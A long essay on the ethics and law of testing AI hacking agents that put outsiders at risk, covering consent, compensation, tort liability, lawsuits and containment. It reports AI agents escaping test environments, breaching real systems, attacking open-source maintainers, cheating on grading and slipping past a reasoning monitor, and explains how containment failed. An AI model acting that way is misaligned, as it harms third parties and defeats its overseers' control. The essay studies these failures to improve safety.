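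Individual consent is missing from most of these conditions for practical and moral reasons. Some writers think researchers should ask bystanders they can identify, but *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies* points out that researchers can isolate volunteers instead, which reduces the risk to near zero and removes the need to ask. Asking can also do harm. In some HIV trials, volunteers stop taking their drugs for a while and may become infectious to their partners. *Ethical considerations for HIV remission clinical research* concludes that seeking the partners' consent is probably too difficult. It could cause conflict or reveal a secret relationship, and some volunteers don't know who their partners are. Earlier trials of vaginal gels against HIV showed that women may not take part if researchers insist on telling their male partners.

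Only part of this reasoning applies to AI tests. Testers can't identify everyone an agent might reach, so a near-zero risk is a sensible substitute for consent. But a tester could have written to the company that shared the fictional target's name without harming anyone's privacy.

### Testing people without telling them

Two experiments in computing show how people react when researchers could have asked for consent and chose not to. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could get security flaws into Linux, the software at the core of most of the world's servers, by disguising them as small repairs. Using false names, they emailed three flawed patches to the volunteers and professionals who maintain Linux. If a maintainer approved one, they planned to disclose the flaw immediately and send a correct version. The university's ethics board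 had decided that this wasn't research on human beings.

The maintainers disagreed. In April 2021, after more dubious patches arrived from the same laboratory, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman told the researchers that his community "does not appreciate being experimented on" and banned contributions from the whole university. Other developers then had to recheck more than 400 earlier patches from the university. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper from a leading security conference. The Linux Foundation's advisory board found that none of the deliberately flawed patches had got into Linux.

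The University of Zurich's experiment ran from late 2024 to early 2025 on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments, without disclosing this, to measure how persuasive they were. Some of the invented commenters claimed personal experiences, and one posed as a rape survivor. The researchers also had a model guess users' age, sex and politics from their past posts, and falsely told it that the users had given informed consent.

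The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators learned of the experiment only after it was over. When they complained, the university replied that the risks had been minimal and the insights important. It nevertheless gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

Both teams said that asking for consent would have ruined their experiments, since people who know about a trick look out for it. Asking each person the day before might well have done so, but some kinds of consent would not. Many companies, for example, send their own staff fake scam emails after telling them that such tests happen from time to time. Wu and Lu could have asked the senior Linux maintainers to agree to the test and let them decide what to tell the others. The Zurich team could have asked the moderators first.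 Even if the maintainers or moderators seemed likely to refuse, that didn't excuse the teams from asking.

Like the Linux maintainers, the maintainer in AISI's tests received flawed code under false names, but this time the project's users were at greater risk. Wu and Lu meant to step in before a bad patch reached anybody's computer, so they put Linux users at very little risk. AISI had no such plan because it didn't know what its agent was doing, and only the maintainer's alertness protected the project's users.

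In another way, AISI behaved better than the researchers in Minnesota and Zurich, whose method was to deceive people. Nobody at AISI chose to deceive the maintainer or to study how they would respond. The maintainer can therefore fairly accuse AISI only of failing to stop an agent from targeting them, not of experimenting on them without permission. A tester who repeated the set-up now would have a weaker defence, because they would know that the agent might try to manipulate real people.

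The maintainer had invited strangers to propose changes, and anyone who does that accepts a good deal of bad code and some dishonesty. But the invitation was to help with the project, and it didn't cover an agent that invented several people to pressure the maintainer. To learn how well agents can manipulate maintainers, AISI could recruit some who are willing to receive manipulative proposals at unannounced times, and have someone block any harmful code they approve.

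## Can compensation make the exposure acceptable?

Most outsiders to an AI test will never agree to the risk because the tester has no way to ask them, but the tester could still promise to pay for any damage. If an agent wipes the dental clinic's records and the tester covers the whole $200,000 loss, the owner ends up no poorer, which raises the question of what complaint she still has.

### Letting people do harm if they pay

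In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked why a society should forbid people to violate each other's rights rather than let them do so if they pay full compensation. Endörfer quotes a definition on which compensation is full if it leaves the victim "no worse off than he otherwise would have been".

Nozick's main answer was that compensation doesn't remove fear. If you know that anyone is allowed to break your arm as long as they compensate you, you will be afraid even if you are certain that they will pay. People who are afraid but never injured get nothing, and no particular attacker owes them anything, because they would have been just as afraid without him. Nozick concluded that society may forbid acts that people would fear even with a guarantee of full compensation. He thought this reason didn't apply to acts that nobody would fear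 if they trusted the promise to pay.

The argument counts against a public rule that lets testers run attack agents on the open internet as long as they pay for the damage. The clinic's owner might not worry much about such a rule if she stood to lose only money, but her patients would, because no payment can make their medical records private again. The argument doesn't count against a single secret test, since the owner can't fear a test she has never heard of.

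Nozick also objected that full compensation lets the person who crosses the line keep all the gains. The user whose storage account OpenAI's agents borrowed for four days apparently lost nothing, so full compensation would be zero. If OpenAI had asked first, the user could have named a price or refused. Compensation for losses therefore doesn't make harmless trespass acceptable.

Nozick thought that a society that bans a risky act sometimes owes compensation to the people it stops. If it forbids someone with epilepsy to drive because he might have a seizure, it should compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. But it owes nothing to someone it forbids to play Russian roulette on his neighbours. A ban on unchecked connections is closer to the ban on roulette, because testers could still run their tests after a few minutes' work.

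### Paying for the risk or for the harm

Nozick saw three ways society could treat an act that might violate someone's rights. It could forbid the act, permit it if the agent pays anyone whose rights are violated, or permit it if the agent pays everyone exposed to the risk.

In the invented test of 1,000 runs, the testers could pay for the risk by sending two cents to each of a million organisations, or pay for the harm by keeping a fund that gives $200,000 to any organisation an agent hits. The average cost is the same, but if an agent hit the clinic, the clinic would have two cents under the first scheme and $200,000 under the second.

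| | Paying for the risk | Paying for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic receives if no agent hits it | 2 cents | Nothing |
| Clinic receives if an agent hits it | 2 cents | $200,000 |
| Average cost of one test | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost if the test hits nobody | $20,000 | Nothing |

Sending out two-cent payments would be absurd in practice, because if each transfer cost 30 cents, the tester would spend $300,000 to hand out $20,000. A million owners would also learn from the accompanying letter about a risk they hadn't known of, and some would spend days searching their logs. Paying the company with the unlucky name is more practical, since its one-in-ten risk is worth $20,000. But a tester who knows enough to pay that company could change the name instead.

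A fund is more sensible, but a single tester can't easily run one. The $20,000 set aside for one test won't cover a $200,000 claim, so testers would have to pool their money or buy insurance. Even a pool of $2 million for 100 tests would run short about 42% of the time, because it would cover ten claims, which is the average number. The pool would need about $3 million to have a 95% chance of covering every claim.

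Nozick noticed that people paid to bear a risk can pool the payments to compensate whoever is harmed. A million owners with two cents each have $20,000 between them. But they don't know one another or know about the test, and the tester can arrange the pool far more cheaply.

### Jeb's arm

Most people would expect the tester to pay the clinic for its actual loss. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists, who judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand, can't explain why.

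His example, which he takes from Kumar, is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm when debris falls from a plane. Like Jeb, ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for the injury. One scheme pays $500,000 to each person hit. Another pays 50 cents to everyone at risk and nothing more. Before anyone is hit, both schemes are worth an average of 50 cents to each person, so people who care only about average results have no reason to reject the second. They would prefer it if it paid a dollar. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb in hospital that the 50 cents he received earlier was his compensation.

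Endörfer considers several replies:

- *Everyone has a duty to help the injured.* If this duty only requires getting Jeb to hospital, he is still far worse off than he needs to be. If it requires giving him the equivalent of $500,000, ex post contractualists can rely on it too. They could then permit flying, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage, which is that it forbids less.
- *People would be afraid of going uncompensated.* Yunmeng Cai makes this point. Endörfer answers that people live with tiny risks all the time, and that a slightly larger payment beforehand would cover the fear.
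- *People are cautious and would rather be insured.* Again, Endörfer says, a large enough payment beforehand would change their minds. This might cost more in total, but contractualists can't add up the extra cost if many people share it.
- *Society could pay for both the risk and the harm.* That scheme is worth a dollar to each person beforehand, so a flat payment of a dollar is just as good, and Jeb again gets almost nothing.

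The objection is strong, though less so if Jeb had a real choice. Someone who turns down fire insurance, spends the savings and then loses his house has a weak claim on the insurer. Jeb would be in a similar position if he had knowingly taken cash instead of cover, though Endörfer thinks it would still be callous to give him nothing more. The outsiders in 2026 made no such choice, so a tester can't tell them they gave up their claim.

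Cai's principle requires anyone who imposes a risk to guarantee compensation that reasonably reduces the harm to its victims. The compensation may be less than full, but it must be guaranteed, so a tester with no insurance and little money can't satisfy the principle by promising to do its best. Endörfer accepts that something like this principle is right, but thinks the ex post view supports it better. On that view, the person who ends up injured has the strongest objection to flying, and paying that person enough answers it.

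The same reasoning would permit a long programme of careful tests. Ex post contractualists object to 100 of the invented tests because about ten owners will lose $200,000 each. If a fund makes up those losses, the strongest remaining objection may come from people who would lose the benefits of testing if the tests were forbidden.

Endörfer admits that this has limits. Compensation may cost so much that the people paying for it have the stronger objection, and nothing compensates a person for death. A fund therefore doesn't justify a test that might shut down a hospital's systems. It also doesn't replace care. Kumar would permit flying only if airlines take due care *and* injured people have a claim to compensation. By that standard, a tester that skips the check on its connection has failed to take due care, however generous its insurance is.

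### Does paying admit a wrong?

A tester who offers money need not be admitting wrongdoing, though the tester's lawyers may worry that it looks that way. In Thomson's example, a neighbour who takes your drug to save her life owes you for it although she did nothing wrong. Endörfer notes that Kumar uses "compensation" in this broad sense, for what people owe a victim whether or not anyone acted wrongly.

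Paying doesn't remove a wrong either. American regulators have often valued a life at around $10 million, so a fair price for a one in six chance of death would be about $1.7 million. If the woman with the revolver left her sleeping housemate a cheque for that amount, the housemate might keep the money, but she would still call the police. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Endörfer quotes, warned against treating compensation as "a toll one must pay in order to get on with it".

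Guaranteeing compensation before a careful test helps justify the test, because the guarantee improves the position of everyone at risk. If the test was careless and compensation is offered only afterward, the offer can repair the damage but can't justify the test.

If the careless test did no damage, there is no loss to compensate. On the view that outsiders have a right to reasonable precautions, the clinic's owner was still entitled to a check on the connection and didn't get it. Two cents doesn't replace the check, and she would probably find the offer insulting. The tester can acknowledge the failure and make the check before the next test. Endörfer mentions that people may owe victims an apology as well as money, and an apology makes sense even when no money is due.

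### Carelessness without damage

The clinic's owner would lose a negligence claim because she suffered no harm. She would have to prove that the tester breached a duty of care to her and that the breach harmed her. In a case that Adar and Perry cite, an American appeal court called speeding "wrongful, but not tortious, if no one is injured". French and German law also require harm.

The rule can deny compensation to people in serious danger. Michael Buckley, a railway pipe fitter, was exposed to asbestos for three years through his employer's negligence. He had no symptoms when he sued over his fear of cancer and the cost of medical checks, and in 1997 the US Supreme Court rejected both claims.

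Adar and Perry want courts to drop the requirement of harm and let people sue over any foreseeable, unreasonable risk. They argue that the law contradicts itself, because it imposes a duty to take care but ignores a breach until someone gets hurt. They also consider it unfair, because the endangered person can only hope to avoid harm while the careless one faces no consequences, and inefficient, because stopping a dangerous act is more direct than making people pay afterwards in the hope that others will learn from it.

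A defender of the present rule could answer the first argument by saying that the duty is only not to *injure* people carelessly, so nobody breaches it until someone is injured. Hurd would reject the second argument because she thinks harmless carelessness wrongs nobody. The third argument is strong when people know about the danger, as the clinic's owner would if she heard on Monday about a test planned for Tuesday. A court order to check the connection would give her what she wants. But most outsiders to AI tests learn about them too late to ask a court to stop them, or never.

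Adar and Perry also discuss nominal damages, punitive damages, damages based on the size of the risk, and making the careless party give up its profits. Under damages based on risk, the clinic would get two cents. If courts also awarded full damages to anyone harmed, the tester would pay for the same expected loss twice.

### Charging for disasters that didn't happen

Some proposals for AI would make developers pay more than current law does. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that a company can't pay for a large enough catastrophe. If an AI system killed a million people, its developer would go bankrupt, so the threat of a larger bill gives it no further reason to be careful. Weil therefore wants courts to add punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

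In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagined an AI system that could cause two kinds of disaster. The probability that it would kill a million people was 1 in 10,000, and the probability that it would wipe out humanity was 1 in a million. Together, these risks amount to about 8,100 expected deaths. At $10 million a life, that comes to roughly $81 billion, which courts would spread over the smaller cases.

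Weil concedes that this works only if there are many smaller cases, or "warning shots", for every catastrophe. He puts the largest current insurance policies at around $10 billion. With 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harm 1,000 times larger than that insurable limit, or about $10 trillion. With only ten, the limit would be $100 billion, and developers would have too little reason to prevent anything worse.

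Courts would also have to change the law a good deal. They now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that there is no precedent for basing them on risks that never materialised.

Weil calls these cases near misses, but they all involve somebody who suffered harm and can sue. The company whose records Claude Opus 4.7 deleted might qualify, but a test that harmed nobody would not, however close it came to disaster. The money would also go to whoever sued, not to the other people in danger. Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that liability has little effect on governments, which often have legal immunity and whose officials care more about politics than damages. Liability might therefore do little to change how AISI runs its tests.

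Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, responds to OpenAI's breaches with a simpler proposal. Someone who blasts with dynamite must pay for the damage even if they took every precaution, because some danger always remains. Porcaro would apply the same rule to advanced AI, since he thinks its safeguards are bound to be imperfect. Courts would then not have to decide how much care was reasonable. The rule would make the most difference to OpenAI's first escape, which used a flaw nobody knew about, and the least to Anthropic's incidents, where a victim could point to the missing check.

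Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied this rule to physical injury and property damage, not to stolen data. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Even if they did, the clinic's owner would still need a loss to sue over.

### Liability can discourage looking for risks

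Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends ordinary negligence law against Weil's proposal for strict liability. Weil argues that negligence law does not cover dangers that no known precaution would prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite such a danger can itself be careless, just as it can be careless to sell a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use.

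He also thinks strict liability is a poor deterrent when the potential damage is enormous. Suppose a developer worth less than a trillion dollars can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of disaster, but one disaster would cost a trillion dollars and the other five trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence law, choosing the safer release improves the developer's chances of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care.

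A more serious problem is that both kinds of liability may discourage a company from looking for dangers in its own products. Looking creates evidence that victims can use against the company, including evidence that it knew about the risk, which can expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying for AI because most of the people who could discover the risks work for the developers.

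Anthropic searched its own test records, and two of the three organisations it first reported on had not noticed the intrusions. Without the search, they might never have known that they had a claim. Fear of lawsuits therefore doesn't always stop a company from looking. But Anthropic searched just after OpenAI's announcement, and a company might be more reluctant once it has seen a competitor in court.

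Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers who cause harm and didn't take reasonable steps to discover and disclose it. He doubts this would be enough and concludes that the law should require developers to investigate risks, with independent parties checking that they do.

Ramakrishnan also identifies a legal gap that affects many of the outsiders in 2026. If a model repeatedly enters someone's database and damages nothing, the owner may still spend a lot of money finding out what happened. He says American tort law offers no redress for this, although it would if someone walked across the owner's field uninvited. To provide redress, a court would have to create a new duty, perhaps by borrowing from computer-crime law.

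### The 2026 incidents in court

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American computer-crime law, lets people sue over damage or loss caused by a violation. Intent is an obstacle to such a suit against OpenAI. *When AI Becomes the Hacker*, a lawyer's commentary on Mondaq, points out that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, so a negligence claim may fit better.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, are more optimistic about using the Act. They think a company could fall under its provision on reckless damage by disabling safeguards while leaving a capable model connected to outside networks. But as they quote it, that provision still requires the person to access a computer *intentionally* without authorisation, and recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows.

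They also cite a 1991 decision that upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. But Morris deliberately released his program onto a network. AISI's case is closer to his than Anthropic's is, because AISI chose to give its attack agents open internet access, while Anthropic mistakenly believed its models were offline. Still, AISI didn't intend its agents to enter anyone's system.

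Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record why they reduced any safeguard, what containment they relied on and who approved it. They think this record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. If Ramakrishnan is right, it could also be evidence against a company that recorded a danger and went ahead.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, initially made his demands outside court. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, he asked OpenAI for money and for the complete record of what its agents had done. The record might be more useful to other outsiders than any payment, since it could help them find out whether the agents had reached them.

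The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco in late September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on California's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" gains access to a computer or causes someone else to. The complaint also cites a state law, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The second law stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI knew what they were doing. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

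California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed on November 16 with a suit that depends less on damage to any particular victim. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about its testing (Stanciuc 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in tests. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

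California is seeking a court order, OpenAI's profits from the conduct and $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the fines would total $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court might count differently. The order and the loss of profits could matter much more. Adar and Perry would allow both remedies for carelessness that harms nobody. But they would let the clinic's owner sue, whereas a public nuisance suit treats the danger as a wrong to the people of California. Even Hurd could accept a penalty on those terms, because it doesn't imply that OpenAI wronged any particular person it put at risk.

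## How far a test must be contained

California says that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but which safeguards are adequate depends on why the risk to outsiders matters. A tester can nearly always make a test safer by spending more money or by making the test less realistic. The accounts of risk differ on when the tester may stop making it safer.

### The Hand rule

An American court gave the best-known answer in 1947. A barge with nobody on board had broken loose in New York harbour, drifted into a tanker and sunk, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on it. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden is smaller than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss the accident would cause.

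Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the fair comparison is between the burden of a precaution and the expected loss it prevents. An expected-outcome consequentialist would make the same comparison.

The invented test of 1,000 runs has an expected loss to outsiders of $20,000. If isolating the agents would cost $15,000 and cut the risk by 90%, the Hand rule requires it, because it would prevent $18,000 of expected loss. If the possible loss were half as large, at $100,000, the expected loss would be $10,000. Isolation would then prevent only $9,000 of it, so the tester could leave the agents connected.

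The rule applies to each extra precaution separately, which makes it hard to justify several layers of protection. In the original example, isolating the agents leaves an expected loss of $2,000. Live monitoring that cost $5,000 and removed 90% of this loss would save only $1,800, so the rule doesn't require it. But that assumes the isolation works. If there is a one in ten chance that somebody has left the connection open, checking is worth up to $1,800 and takes a few minutes.

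### When isolation costs more than it saves

Several other accounts may still require isolation when the possible loss is only $100,000. If McCarthy's scale requires the benefit to be at least twice the burden on others, the tester may skip isolation only if doing so saves at least $18,000. It saves $15,000, so the tester would have to isolate the agents. On Smith's view, isolation matters because any harm would then need a special explanation, and halving the loss doesn't change that.

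The Hand rule also gives no weight to intrusions that do no damage. If isolation cuts the risk of such intrusions by 90% as well, the chance of at least one during the invented test falls from 63% to 9.5%. That reduction is a strong reason to pay for isolation if owners have a right to decide who uses their computers.

Those who want consent would let agents enter only the systems of organisations that had agreed to it. They would also want near-zero risk for everyone else, as the Zika panel did. Isolation lowers the chance of at least one loss from 9.5% to 1%, which is closer to that standard.

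The domination account leaves the amount of containment to an overseer answerable to outsiders. That overseer might well insist on isolation that burdens the tester more than it benefits the outsiders.

On a compensation account, a tester may guarantee full payment for any damage instead of isolating the agents. With a possible loss of $100,000, the tester can skip isolation and expect to pay $10,000 in claims. With a possible loss of $200,000, isolation and the remaining claims would cost $17,000 on average, against $20,000 for claims alone, so the tester would isolate the agents. A tester who has to pay for all the damage therefore makes the same choices as one who follows the Hand rule, but the victims get paid. Compensation works only for losses that money can make good.

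| Account | What the tester must do | Isolation if the loss is $200,000 | If it is $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | Cause no harm in the end | Depends on what happens | Depends on what happens |
| Expected outcomes (Hand rule) | Take every precaution that costs less than the loss it prevents | Required | Not required |
| Risk as a harm | The same, counting the risk as well as the loss | Required | Required |
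| Right against risk that benefits can outweigh | Take precautions unless skipping them does much more good than harm | Required | Required if "much more" means twice |
| Right against normal harm | Make sure harm would need a special explanation | Required | Required |
| Right to reasonable precautions | Take the care that is reasonable | Required | Depends on the standard of care |
| Justifiability to each person | Take precautions that burden each payer less than the risk burdens each outsider | Required if enough people share the cost | Required if enough people share the cost |
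| Non-domination | Obey an overseer who answers to outsiders | Up to the overseer | Up to the overseer |
| Consent | Enter only willing organisations' systems, with near-zero risk to others | Required | Required |
| Compensation | Guarantee payment for any harm | Optional, but cheaper than paying claims | Optional, and dearer than paying claims |

The accounts disagree mainly about burdensome precautions. Looking up a company's name or checking a connection takes so little effort that nearly every account in the table that requires any precaution would require these checks. Someone judging the 2026 tests can therefore often reach a verdict without choosing between the accounts.

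### A judgement that went out of date

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and colleagues warned that tests for dangerous capabilities could do harm while they were running. AISI had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk, but it admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced."

The admission matters because the same connection can be acceptable for one model and careless for the next. In the invented test, with a possible loss of $200,000, isolation is worth $15,000 once the chance of a loss exceeds about 1 in 12,000 per run. The tester could reasonably leave an older model connected if its chance was 1 in 100,000, but not the next model if its chance is 1 in 10,000, even though the network hasn't changed. AISI may have been right to accept the risk originally. Its mistake was not having a safeguard that forced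 it to reconsider, such as a rule that staff must justify the connection again for each new model.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. It admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all".

### Access to the network

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access in its hacking tests, and it is building finer network controls into its simulated networks. The agents need to download tools, which is a reason to let them reach a few download sites, but not to let them open accounts and send files to strangers.

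Cutting an agent off from the internet takes more than removing its direct connection. OpenAI's agents had none, but the service that supplied their software packages was online, and they got it to pass on their requests. So a tester has to check which systems the agent's machine can reach, and what those systems can reach in turn. OpenAI now bars high-risk tests from the internet even by indirect routes, apart from a controlled service that supplies cached material. It is also putting two independent layers of network control around these tests.

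Layers of containment protect more when they fail independently. If each of two independent layers stops nine escape attempts in ten, one attempt in 100 gets through. If both layers depend on the same setting, one mistake can disable both. Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment, so when the configuration was wrong, there was little else to stop Claude.

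### Checking the isolation and the task

Anthropic now asks testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to break out first, under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This trial should run without internet access, and ideally inside a second sealed environment, because it could otherwise endanger outsiders too. A tester who plans many runs should repeat the trial many times. A weakness that the model would find in one run in 1,000 has a 63% chance of turning up in 1,000 trial runs.

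The check is worth doing even in a well-run laboratory. When Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led them to compromise an outside system.

Testers also need to check that the task has a solution. ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face breach, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they shared ways of getting out. AISI found that mistakes in its own instructions had sometimes led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task within the limits set for it. Such mistakes don't fully explain the agents' behavior, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed.

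A test of the limits of a model's abilities will include some tasks that may be unsolvable. The tester can at least give the model a way to stop, which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have lacked.

### Telling the agent what is off limits

None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were in scope. AISI's instructions were better because they named the simulated networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits (OpenAI's account of outside tests, 2026). But they didn't say how agents were allowed to use the open internet.

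Anthropic now recommends giving the model an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of a claim, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody has left the connection open, but the claim would then be false and would give the model a reason to treat every real system it finds as part of the simulation.

There is good evidence that telling a model what is off limits helps. AISI later gave GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, a hacking task with simulated open-source projects outside its assignment. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra pursued attacks on those projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't address internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the instructions prohibited it. In its own tests, OpenAI found that models could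 be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products.

A sentence in a prompt costs almost nothing, so a tester has no excuse for leaving it out. But it can make other precautions look unnecessary. If the sentence reduced losses in the invented test as much as it reduced Astra's attacks, the expected loss would fall from $20,000 to about $670, and the Hand rule would no longer require isolation.

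Relying on that calculation would be unwise. Two attacks in 500 simulated runs are weak evidence of how another model would behave on a real network, and even a rate of 0.4% means about four attacks in 1,000 runs. AISI also reported that Astra tried to ask permission 81% of the time, but went ahead 27% of the time after receiving only automated messages. AISI now holds that good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits.

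### Live monitoring and the power to stop

AISI's agents began taking unsanctioned actions on July 25, but its security team didn't notice until the morning of July 28, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI is now introducing live monitoring of each evaluation that can flag or block actions outside the evaluation's scope.

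An alert is of little use if nobody acts on it. OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the June 27 alert, although they had learned that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route through the network. Under OpenAI's new procedure, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This is an improvement because uncertainty is now a reason to stop. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

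Anthropic has also built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a human. When it tested this monitor and several others on the earlier incidents, the live monitor caught the behaviour reliably. A new set of monitors that review the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they classified the environment as simulated on the basis of that reasoning. A monitor therefore needs to check where the commands go as well as how the model explains them.

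Such a monitor does not have to spoil a test of hacking skill. It can let the agent attack the simulated network without limit and block everything else, so testers can remove the usual safeguards against hacking without removing every safeguard.

These reforms do much less to address domination. None of them gives outsiders, or anyone who answers to them, the power to stop a test. Even the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI is part of the board of OpenAI's own foundation.

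### Responsibility for outside contractors

Irregular's open connection affected more than one developer. On July 29 the firm told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during its tests. In one test, the fictional target's name matched a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. Each developer had relied on a contractor's environment being closed.

Anthropic said in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is the right attitude towards outsiders. The dental clinic has no contract with the developer or the contractor and can't know how they divided the work. If each could meet its duty by trusting the other to check the connection, a misunderstanding between them would leave nobody responsible for checking. Having both check takes a few extra minutes. The developer can still recover money from a careless contractor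 afterwards, without involving the clinic.

Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to its rules on isolation, checking, scope and monitoring. It resumed outside hacking tests on those terms. In August OpenAI promised only to review its approach, including how it assesses requests for internet access and when a test must stop. Irregular has added safeguards and is writing a paper on good practice.

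AISI is a harder case, because it is supposed to test developers' models independently. A developer can refuse to supply a model without its classifiers unless the test is safe. But a developer that can dictate every detail of the test could also use safety as an excuse to prevent an embarrassing one. Anthropic's rule for tests that need the internet is a reasonable compromise. Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. A third party could settle any disagreement.

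### Realism against safety

The $15,000 cost of isolation doesn't include the harm that could follow if a sealed test fails to show what a model would do in the world. Suppose isolation adds a 1% chance that the tester misses a weakness, and that criminals would use that weakness to cause $2 million of damage after the model's release. This adds $20,000 to the expected cost of isolation, bringing it to $35,000. Isolation still prevents only $18,000 of expected loss during the test, so the Hand rule now favours the open connection.

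A tester can make this argument honestly, but it compares only two options. A connection to a few approved sites, with a live monitor, might reveal the same weakness with a small fraction of the risk. The tester should have to show that the extra information depends on the part of the connection that endangers people.

Some of the exposure in 2026 produced no useful information about the models' hacking skill. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many agents had already found the correct answers by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found the answers.

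Testers can also make the target more realistic instead of opening the network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network whose design had been through a security review and which had no deliberately planted way in. AISI still switched off the models' hacking safeguards. Both models solved the challenge, so AISI learned, without targeting a real company, that they could break into a well-defended network.

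Simulation is less reliable for finding out whether a model *would* attack a real company. In Anthropic's replications, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to know what they would do if they thought the victims were real. Better simulations may help, since the leading models of late 2025 couldn't reliably tell some simulated coding tasks from real use. Until testers can build equally convincing simulations of long hacking tasks, they will sometimes have a good reason to want a live connection, and Anthropic is right that the field needs to discuss how to weigh that realism against the risk.

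Containing a test can also delay it. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents and had resumed them by the end of August. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements. Both companies could wait because they also decide when to release their models. An untested model may do more harm than a risky test, but a developer that can't yet test its model safely can also postpone the release. AISI can't make a developer wait, so it has a better excuse for running a risky test in a hurry, provided it has already taken the precautions that add little delay.

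## What must be disclosed, to whom and when

Even a well-contained test can go wrong, and the tester will usually know much more about what happened than the outsiders do. The owner of the dental clinic won't learn that an attack agent could have reached her server unless the tester tells her. Whether the tester owes her that information, and how soon, depends on what disclosure is meant to achieve.

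### Why tell anyone?

On an outcome-based account, testers have nothing to apologise for if a test harmed nobody, but disclosing it can prevent harm from the next one. They should tell those who can help prevent that harm, such as other testers, contractors and the makers of faulty software. For example, after its agents exploited flaws in JFrog's package software, OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog and helped it check the repairs.

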